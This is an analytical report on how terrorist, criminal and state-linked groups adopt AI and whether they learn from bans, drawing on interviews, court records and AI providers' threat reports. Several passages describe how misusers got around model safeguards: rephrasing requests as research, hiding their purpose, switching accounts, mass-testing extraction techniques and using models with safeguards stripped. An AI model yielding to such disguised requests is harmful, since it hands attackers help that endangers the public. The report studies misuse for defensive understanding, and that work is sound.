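Some early experiments were crude. Daniel Siegel, an investigator at the research firm Graphika, found chatbots that imitated dead or imprisoned Islamic State militants. He told the news website Context that their answers were generic, and that it was unclear whether the group or its supporters had made the chatbots.

The group's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan, was more systematic. It has reportedly held AI training courses for its propaganda arm since 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. In March 2024, after gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall outside Moscow, a news bulletin with AI-generated presenters appeared on a server used by Islamic State supporters. GNET lists two more AI-made videos from that May,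 about attacks in the Afghan province of Bamiyan and the city of Kandahar.

A synthetic newsreader is useful because the police cannot identify or arrest him. The branch and its supporters used AI for three bulletins in about two months, which showed that they could make it part of their ordinary media work. Showing that they also got better at it would require comparing the bulletins and allowing for any improvement in the video software.

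AI has also made translation easier for terrorist groups, which used to need volunteers who knew the right languages. Islamic State supporters have used Whisper, an open-weight speech-recognition model from OpenAI, to help translate propaganda. According to Asia Times, the United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was also using AI to translate its messages.

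More videos in more languages do not necessarily bring in more recruits. CSIS points out that most terrorist propaganda fails and that many people who see it reject it. A group can count what it publishes but may never find out why a particular recruit joined, so it gets little feedback on whether its propaganda works.

### How two movements adopt technology

The al-Malahem Electronic Army, which is linked to al-Qaeda, also released a guide to chatbots in 2024. CSIS cites a report that an al-Qaeda affiliate has held workshops on making visual propaganda with AI.

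Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University who wrote the Asia Times article, thinks the two movements differ in temperament. The Islamic State wanted to hold territory and display its power immediately, and it rewards whoever produces a visible effect. Al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations and vets its messages more carefully.

The Khorasan branch's English-language magazine shows the faster approach. In June 2025 it declared that learning about AI was a religious duty for every Muslim and gave practical advice on deepfakes and surveillance. After other jihadist groups reportedly ridiculed the religious claim, the publishers withdrew it but kept the practical advice. According to Newser, an earlier issue had ranked the main commercial models and recommended privacy-focused tools for sensitive questions.

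This is one of the clearer public examples of a terrorist organization revising its guidance on AI after feedback. But the feedback came from rivals who objected to the theology, so the publishers did not learn from it whether their practical advice worked.

Parts of al-Qaeda's media network have been more interested in theory. In 2025 the pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation published six installments of a series of Western strategic writing on war, translated into Arabic. Several of the texts discussed whether AI could change the nature of war. Harmouch thinks the choice of texts reflects al-Qaeda's belief that endurance and political will can defeat an enemy with better technology.

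Harmouch's comparison rests mainly on what the movements and their supporters publish, which may be a poor guide to how an individual cell behaves. She herself finds that both movements use AI for many of the same practical purposes. In Nigeria, a faction aligned with the Islamic State and its main rival both set up specialist AI units.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Cook, Klein and Molas (2024) wrote in *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* that terrorists' use of AI to process and analyze data was still unconfirmed. GNET described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication".

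In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge University, published a very different account of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. She had interviewed 27 former members, most of them more than once. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions used AI before, during and after attacks. Klein told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research.

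The former members described all four processes of organizational learning. The factions acquired knowledge from foreign jihadists, who came to their camps between 2023 and 2025. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from the faction aligned with the Islamic State. The trainers supplied laptops, helped to set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. By contrast, the students of the online bomb-making course in 2011 had not met their teachers in person and could not go back to them for help.

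Specialist units then distributed what the factions had learned. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at 5 to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed their questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back the answers. The units also asked AI what had gone wrong in an attack. They built some of what they knew into their routines and trained commanders.

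They also became good at keeping access to AI tools. When a model refused a request, trained users tried to get around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help. If a provider blocked an account, they switched to another.

Fighters who got advice from a chatbot still had to practice. Fighters had been dying at the trenches around Nigerian army bases, so a commander asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches on motorcycles. Ingram recounts in a newsletter that mechanics then adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and jumped them until they stopped falling in. They later captured one of the bases.

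"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", a former fighter told Juelich, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). In the case of the trenches, the chatbot helped with the plan, but the riders still learned by trial and error, though away from enemy fire.

Another former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. AI could have made that lesson clearer, or the fighter could have credited it with a decision his commanders would have made anyway after losing 60 men.

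The interviews are the best available evidence that a terrorist organization has learned to use AI, but former members may misremember or exaggerate. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A dated list of the factions' attacks, with casualties on both sides, would help show whether results improved after the AI units began work.

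The accounts mostly concern 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have become much better since then, and the models have also become more capable. Boko Haram is also not a typical terrorist group, because it has camps where members can practice and fights often enough to get frequent feedback. RAND's earlier work suggests that such a group should learn unusually well with or without AI.

### The Delhi cell

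On November 10, 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people. UNI's *NIA Files 7,500-Page Charge sheet Against 10 Accused* reports that India's National Investigation Agency has charged ten people linked to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. One of the ten, the alleged ringleader Umer Un Nabi, died in the explosion.

The agency alleges that Jasir Bilal Wani, whom it calls the cell's "in-house engineer", used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). CSIS says he also drew on YouTube. The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for 'terror engineering'* cites officials as saying that the accused also made such rockets and tested them in a forest in Kashmir.

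If the allegations are true, the cell got useful output from ChatGPT and took it as far as field tests. But the reported questions were about rockets, and the attack in Delhi used a car bomb, so the questions are weak evidence that AI contributed to the 11 deaths. The cell may have given up on rockets because they did not work, or it may have been developing both weapons at once, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

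The tests make this case more useful for studying learning than a single attack would be. Like the weapons cell in Yemen, this cell could see how its rockets performed and go back to a chatbot with questions. Investigators with both the test dates and Wani's chat history could check whether he asked about specific failures and whether later rockets flew better.

The cell did not owe its existence to AI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast*, investigators think Nabi began rebuilding a dormant network in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and more than three years before the bombing.

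### Attackers who act alone

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London nonprofit, counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but AI did not necessarily cause them, since many of the attackers might have killed without it.

Several of the best-known cases each involve only one person. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel and died there. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information. He seems to have made only one attempt, which left several people with minor injuries.

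In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed himself in the blast. According to federal investigators, he had asked an AI chat program about explosives shortly before an associate came to stay, and the two men experimented in his garage. The associate had also supplied him with chemicals. Because the bomber had materials, a partner and some practice, it is hard to say how much the chatbot helped.

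The same month, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. AI may have helped him plan the attack, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, but a stabbing requires little technical knowledge. The article also discusses a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT in planning an attack. That case raised the question of when an AI company should warn the police.

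Lists of such cases can mix very different uses of AI. The German broadcaster DW's list includes the man accused of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Prosecutors said he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of people fleeing a fire, which would have been little help in starting one. Several people in these cases had no clear political aim, so they were not terrorists in the usual sense, but anyone who plans an attack alone has the same difficulty in learning.

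Most terrorists carry out only one attack, because they die or go to prison and can't apply what they learned to another. They can still improve their preparation. Someone can question a chatbot for months, change the plan and test equipment, and get some feedback from each step. But these steps don't show how the person will cope with fear, a locked door or a police officer who arrives early.

A movement can learn from an attack even if the attacker never gets to try again. Other supporters can study news reports and court records and publish advice based on what went wrong. Supporters already share advice on using AI. DW cites two researchers who found supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations on messaging channels. Some also split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In March 2025, according to CREST, an Islamic State supporter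 released a video in which an AI-generated figure gave bomb-making instructions.

This kind of learning is haphazard. The movement sees the attack but usually not the attacker's chat history, so it may not know which advice was wrong. Nobody has to read or follow the guides. If the next attacker does better, the reason may be a newer model rather than anything the movement learned.

The cases are easiest to compare by level of competence.

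| Case | Access to a model | Useful output | Use in an operation | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist media | Easy from 2022 | Videos, images and translations | Regular publication | Little evidence of more recruits |
| Boko Haram | Shared accounts and outside help | Advice on weapons and tactics | Specialist units | Gains that former members describe but nobody has measured |
| Delhi cell | At least one public chatbot | Research on rockets | Field tests | Deaths from a different weapon |
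| Lone attackers | Usually a public chatbot | From pictures to advice on explosives | Mostly a single attack | Deaths in some cases, with AI's contribution unclear |

### Why experts disagree

CSIS expects AI to change terrorism gradually. Most terrorist groups are cautious about technology because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group to the police. They also have little reason to experiment, because guns and several types of bomb, which accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade, still work. Even with a good plan, untrained people often fail because of stress or poor organization. CSIS therefore predicts that less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent, but that sophisticated attacks will not rise dramatically.

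Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, agrees that simple attacks are the most likely, but he is more worried about them. He thinks AI can enable people without technical skills to build things, and that small groups will be able to attack chosen targets from a distance with partly autonomous drones. He expects such attacks within the next few years. A terrorist group may accept a drone that an army might reject for often hitting the wrong person. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI firms, and he acknowledges this commercial interest.

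There is little evidence yet to test this forecast. Some researchers believe that al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify drones, but Harmouch describes the evidence as indirect.

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Around a third of the answers gave usable help that an attacker couldn't easily find through a web search. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

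That last result matters for learning because a technique this simple is explicit knowledge, which a movement could spread in a sentence.

Each prompt in the test was a single question with no follow-up, so the results probably understate what a persistent user could get. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) supports this. Staff of the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, kept trying after four popular chatbots had blocked them in some way, and got attack plans from each in less than 12 hours. But both tests measured only whether chatbots gave useful output, not how many people would go on to carry out an attack. CSIS notes that untrained people frequently fail during the attack itself.

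The public record may also become less informative as groups improve. CSIS counted 368,944 downloadable text-generating models on one website in May 2026. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open-weight models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of its requests. If groups learned to run such models themselves, providers would see less of their activity.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which groups to watch. CSIS describes the typical group, which has few experts and little time to experiment. Boko Haram, by contrast, had camps, foreign support and constant fighting. CSIS accepts that even small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks.

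Boko Haram also seems to have adopted AI quickly. The former members say foreign jihadists were teaching its commanders to use chatbots in 2023, roughly a year after ChatGPT first came out. By comparison, Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda wasn't using social media more, and that three years later it was doing so in earnest.

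## Do groups caught misusing AI improve between attempts?

An AI provider can read what a group asked before and after a failure, which interviews and court records rarely reveal. Providers' case reports are therefore the best source for tracking one group across successive attempts.

However, Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 are not a fair sample, because it describes them as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 biological research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The cases also leave out groups that gave up or were never detected, so they can show how some groups change but not how many do.

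### The rocket cell in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen was working on three weapons at once: the guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They used Claude for the software that steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight, and tested the results in simulation. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the cell hid its purpose and got enough help to continue.

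When the cell launched the rocket, it reached the third level of competence, which is building a model's output into an operation. The rocket appears to have failed, so the cell did not reach the fourth level, which is causing the intended effect. The members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong, so they were at least trying to interpret the result. A second flight would be the next step in their learning, but Anthropic reports none.

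Even if a second flight succeeded, the improvement could have come from Claude rather than the cell's members. Their conversations with Claude would help show which. Members who had learned something would describe the next problem more precisely and notice if Claude repeated the old mistake.

The cell's offline simulation toolkit is better evidence that it kept some capability after the ban. The toolkit needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, so the cell could keep testing designs. But a simulator contains its makers' assumptions about the rocket, and one of those assumptions may have caused the failure. The cell would have to correct the simulator with data from the real flight, and whether it did so before losing Claude's help is unclear.

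### The platform for virologists

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Such research can also help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

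The request led Anthropic to the platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks, under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists could still reach Claude through other companies, so the ban disrupted them less than it did the operator.

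The operator also changed the platform. Before the ban, the platform could already use a competitor's model when Claude refused to answer. After the ban, the developer made it rely on other models for sensitive biology and added an automated test to check that it did. The developer got Claude to write much of the code by hiding its purpose.

The automated test is a good example of stored knowledge. If a new programmer who had never heard of the ban accidentally undid the change, they would see the test fail. This fits the definition of organizational learning fairly well, since the platform changed in response to experience and the change no longer depends on anyone's memory.

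But the operator learned how to serve customers, not how to do virology. The chikungunya research also advanced during this period, but Claude's recorded contribution was editorial help, and the scientists' own expertise is enough to explain their progress. The operator's quick return is even easier to explain, because someone with paying customers can afford new accounts and has a good reason to open them.

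### Thirty companies in four days

A Russian-speaking criminal operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 previously broke into hotel booking and financial platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

The group then used the same skills against the AI industry. It got an AI company's automated testing system to expose the company's credentials, which let the group use several providers' models at the company's expense. Next, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one successful approach, with small changes for each target.

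Turning one success into a routine is some evidence of learning. But four days is too short to show that the change lasted, and the operation may have moved quickly only because it ran many agents in parallel, some of them on publicly available software.

These thirty attacks could still provide unusually good data for a progress curve, because one group attacked similar targets over a few days, leaving little time for a new model to affect the results. A drop from 20 tries by the agents at each of the first ten companies to 5 at each of the last ten would be strong evidence of improvement. But Anthropic has not published the number of tries or how many attacks succeeded.

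The group's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Trying a new route after each failure shows persistence, but it doesn't show that the group was getting closer. The group had improved its access to AI and its ability to run intrusions, but it had not reached its goal. The campaign was not a complete failure by ordinary criminal standards, because stolen credentials for AI models can be resold.

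### Agents that keep notes

GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha. At least two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computing. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive cyber operations. The group targeted about fifty organizations. It stole student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

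The group's agents saved target lists, stolen passwords, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion, so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws, tested their ideas on copies of the products in a laboratory and consulted a knowledge base that grew over time. Some of this work continued while the group's members were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

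A list of stolen passwords saves intruders work but does not make them more skilled. The knowledge base is closer to learning, because what the agents find in one product can guide their search of the next. But Anthropic gives a figure for only one month, so outsiders cannot compare it with an earlier month's figure for the same model.

The members' education could also explain this, since people who study computing and train at a security company should be able to direct such agents from the start. If the student had got the job and left, the others would have kept the files but lost the student's training.

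The Russian espionage team that kept its procedures in files automated even more of its response to failure. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software when they had, so people did not have to understand why the old version had failed. Unless later rebuilds took fewer tries on the same model, the team had automated trial and error without learning from it.

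### Twelve thousand tries

One of the clearest examples of deliberate experimentation comes from a Chinese AI company, one of several that Anthropic found secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. The company wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic does not normally reveal in full, so it sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

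The record includes failures as well as successes, and the developer evidently used the results to decide what to do next. This is stronger evidence of learning than there is in the other cases. But the knowledge may not stay useful for long, because Anthropic can change its defenses once it sees what worked.

Another of these developers, Zhipu, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, a model with strong safeguards in that field. It eventually gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If Zhipu's results improved after that, the easier targets would explain the improvement.

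### Operators who returned to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Stop News, a covert influence operation OpenAI had exposed in October 2024, came back after a ban. Such operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Stop News came from Russia, apparently from a marketing company, and ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain.

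When the operators returned, they made far fewer images and concentrated on text, including scripts for short videos. In the most elaborate cases, they had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a description of suitable footage for each. They apparently gave these descriptions to another company's model to make the video, and had ChatGPT translate the script into French. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed several times during 2025.

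The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, found that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The operators may have learned from those reports how they had been detected, much as Colombian traffickers learned from the evidence that prosecutors disclosed. But AI video tools were also improving at the time, and a marketing company might have switched to video even without a ban.

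The operators had become more ambitious in producing videos, but their new methods did not attract much of an audience or make them noticeably more persuasive. In August 2025 the operation's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube and TikTok channels did better, with about 1,900 followers each. Views of its TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300, and OpenAI saw no sign that the videos had spread any further. One French caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so nobody with good French seems to have checked it.

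OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation from 3 to 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, but the operation may not have declined. The first rating relied largely on the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites, and researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional.

Other operators move to a different provider. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI linked it to A2Z, an actor it had disrupted the year before. A warning from OpenAI about returning users also helped Anthropic find a political campaign in Kenya. Its operator had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like ordinary citizens' views, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no real audience for the campaign. These cases show that operators can easily survive a ban by one company, but switching providers doesn't take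 much skill.

Scam centers also tend to restart after a disruption, usually with some changes. After WhatsApp closed the fake investment groups of one operation, probably based in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. This was a way to limit the damage, but they could have thought of it without any previous experience of bans. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI later banned accounts belonging to scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations.

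Some operators have learned from public discussion. Scammers in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to remove a well-known sign of AI writing from their messages, probably because people had been talking about it online for months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a propagandist, probably in Russia, who made similar requests. In one article on a Ghanaian website, someone had removed the sign but left the text garbled, apparently without checking the result.

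### A plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticized China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts, including negative comments about her and complaints about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused to help.

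At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six original topics, and OpenAI found matching memes and hashtags online.

The campaign did improve its first hashtag, which was in awkward Japanese, and some accounts began using a more natural version in November. But a colleague who knew Japanese could have corrected it in a minute, and the change did not help much. The most popular video that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had four views, and no meme on the art website Pixiv had more than 108. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

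The campaign was part of a much larger program that the user called "cyber special operations". The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. They listed more than 100 tactics by theme and described experiments with AI models that the teams ran on their own computers. In one report, an official noted that an attempt to use forged American court documents against a dissident's account was unfinished but showed potential.

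An organization that records its tactics and reviews its experiments has much of what it needs in order to learn. The Islamic State's forms for drone crews served a similar purpose. But the program seems to have achieved little, judging by the user's own figures. Of more than 50,000 posts that one unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, and someone who reports to superiors may exaggerate successes. Some of the program's harassment may also have worked better than its posts, since the reports mention dissidents who became less active or gave up entirely.

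Even if later posts reached more people, this would not show that the operators had become better at writing them. In another case, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single request to ChatGPT. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. A propaganda team could therefore get far more views by gaining access to a popular account, without improving its use of AI.

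### Where does the group keep what it knows?

A group that uses AI can keep knowledge in its members, in saved files or in software it has built, and it can also rely on knowledge in a model that someone else owns. Where the knowledge is held affects what the group loses when it is banned from the model or loses a skilled member.

| Where the knowledge is | Example | After a ban | After a skilled member leaves |
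|---|---|---|---|
| People | The computing students in GTG-10007 | The group keeps it | The group loses it, unless others have learned it |
| Saved files | Records of targets and instructions for agents | The group keeps its own copies but needs another model to use them fully | The group keeps it, if someone can still use the files |
| Software built with AI | The Yemeni cell's simulator | The software still runs | The software still runs, but may be hard to repair |
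| The provider's model | Claude's ability to write guidance software | The group loses it until it finds another model | The group keeps it |

People still do much of the work in some campaigns that use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used fake journalists and a fake think tank. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators had hired people in Latin America to do research for the think tank. These employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the think tank published came from them rather than from ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents. Losing ChatGPT would make those tasks harder, but the employees would keep the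 knowledge they already had.

Saved files can spread knowledge through a group with very little effort. Anthropic linked one influence operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operation's members shared an AI agent platform whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. They added to the files over time, and the agent followed the same rules for everyone. One member loaded the movement's founding doctrine so that others could reuse it. In the four-process model of learning, a member who updates such a file both stores a lesson and distributes it.

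This is convenient, but a mistake in the file will spread as easily as a good idea. The files can also be as incriminating as the terrorists' records that Jacob Shapiro described. This operation's memory files helped Anthropic describe how the operation worked.

Some groups also write instructions for people. A local state security bureau in China had Claude produce daily reports on dissidents, then wrote a manual for the procedure, including the instructions to give the model. An office that had never used Claude could follow the manual with a different model. The manual would help less in judging whether a report was accurate, since that depends on what the reader knows about the dissidents.

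A group can get knowledge from a provider's model more easily than from any other source, but it can also lose that knowledge more easily. The Yemeni cell avoided the slow and risky work of recruiting software engineers or training its members to do their work, but this left it with less skill of its own when Anthropic closed the accounts. It could get much of that help back by finding another capable model, whereas the IRA could not easily replace the American engineer on whom its missile project depended.

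### What survives a ban?

Some groups prepare for a ban before it happens. The Chinese technology company Alibaba, one of the developers that copied Claude's answers, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba had the money and spare accounts to move its traffic quickly to a second set. A provider that saw only Alibaba's return might think the company had learned from the ban, even though the second set already existed.

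Groups also keep the work they finished before a ban. An operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. One of the operator's programs was designed to schedule YouTube videos a month ahead. With enough videos in the queue, the channel could have kept publishing for weeks after Anthropic closed the accounts. It would have looked as active as ever, even though the operator could no longer get new stories from Claude.

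Software built with an AI tool can remain usable after its developer is banned. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform further, but the service could still use the existing version because its AI models run on the service's own equipment.

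The Yemeni toolkit is less valuable to its owners than the Malian platform. The platform already does what the intelligence service wanted, while the toolkit only helps the cell design a rocket that has yet to work. The cell would still have to build the rocket and test it in the field, which Claude could not have done for it.

A ban does more damage if it comes before a group has finished building, but it doesn't remove the group's expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was developing a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages of surveillance had begun. Anthropic connects the account to S2T, a surveillance company whose leaked brochure had advertised very similar abilities by 2023. If that connection is right, the company lost its access to Claude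 and some unfinished software, but kept staff who had known how to build such systems for years.

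## Are misusers as a whole becoming more capable?

We can learn little about misusers in general from case histories, so the 832 Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are better evidence. The share of these accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, which could have several quite different causes.

### The accounts and their scores

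Automated filters and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts, which the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for malicious cyber activity too, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to show which methods the user had tried. The sample therefore probably leaves out people who were banned after a single request.

The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. The 13,873 matches covered 482 techniques, from scouting a target to damaging it. The researchers then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

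| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can help with the request, an interface that can automate the work |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so that an account would still stand out if one part was missing. For example, a user who has built working malicious software with Claude but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60 rather than zero.

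This makes sense for a company that wants to catch such people early. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The average score could rise because more users got useful output from Claude, even if the number who harmed anyone didn't.

The score also partly measures the AI. Up to 35 points depend on what the model can do and how the user accesses it, so someone may score higher just by sending the same request to a better model.

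Most of the rise seems to have come from accounts moving out of the lowest category. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used an 11-month version of the same data, with 793 accounts, and found that fewer than 1% of them were at high or critical risk. If many accounts score just below the boundary between low and medium, a small increase in scores can move a lot of them across it. For instance, if 23% of accounts were less than three points below the boundary, adding three points to every account would produce the whole rise.

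### What predicts a high score?

The median account tried 16 techniques in each half of the year. Guru and colleagues note that such a range might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years earlier. It is no longer much evidence of skill, since the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

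Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and the tools they used. Skill is part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

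If skilled users score only slightly higher than unskilled ones, a rise in scores is weak evidence of a rise in skill. The true correlation may be stronger than 0.28, however, because Claude must sometimes misjudge a user's skill, and such errors weaken a correlation. The way Anthropic finds accounts may weaken it too. If investigators rarely look at unskilled users unless their requests are alarming, the unskilled users in the sample will look more dangerous than unskilled users in general. Comparing the average skill grade in the two halves would test more directly whether users had become more skilled.

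The stage of the attack at which people used Claude predicted scores best. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines inside a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Such work became somewhat more common during the year. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12%, and phishing (using deceptive messages to get into a system) fell by 8.6%.

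### A higher share without any improvement

Suppose there are two kinds of misuser. Preparatory users ask Claude for help preparing an attack, for example by writing malicious software, and 20% of them score medium or higher. Live operators use Claude inside a victim's network, and 80% of them score medium or higher. Both percentages stay the same while live operators become a larger share of the sample.

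| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Live operators, as a share of accounts | 22% | 60% |
| Preparatory users, as a share of accounts | 78% | 40% |
| Live operators at medium risk or above | 80% | 80% |
| Preparatory users at medium risk or above | 20% | 20% |
| All accounts at medium risk or above | 33% | 56% |

The total rises from 0.22 × 80% + 0.78 × 20% ≈ 33% in the first half to 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 20% = 56% in the second, even though nobody has improved. The additional live operators might be experienced intruders who used to do this work by hand and have only just started using Claude.

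The example only works with a very large change in the mix, though, and the techniques in the real data shifted by only about a tenth. If live operators had grown from 22% to 30% of accounts, the total would have risen to just 38%, leaving about 18 of the 23 percentage points to be explained by something else. Anthropic could check this by calculating what the second half's total would have been with the first half's mix of activities.

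Some people may also have moved from preparation to live operations during the year. They may have learned how to do this, or they may have just asked an agent to carry out the next step.

### Better detection and better models

Better detection could also produce the whole rise. For example, there might be 600 low-risk misusers and 300 at medium risk or above in each half of the year. If the provider caught 200 of the low-risk users and 100 of the riskier ones in the first half, 33% of the accounts it found would be at medium risk or above. If it caught 200 low-risk users and 255 riskier ones in the second half, that share would rise to 56%. This would require the provider to become about two and a half times as good at finding riskier users and no better at finding low-risk ones.

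That is a big improvement, but Anthropic was also changing its detection around that time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used an AI agent to break into networks and extort the victims. In response, the company began to develop a classifier for this kind of activity. The second half of the study year started in September. If the classifier came into use soon afterwards, Anthropic would have found more live operators even without an increase in their number.

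Better AI is another possible cause, since new models came out during the year. The software around a model also matters. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they could attack a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. When the firm connected the same model to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivaled the top-ranked model, which had scored 67 points higher. An attacker who installed such software would quickly look much more capable.

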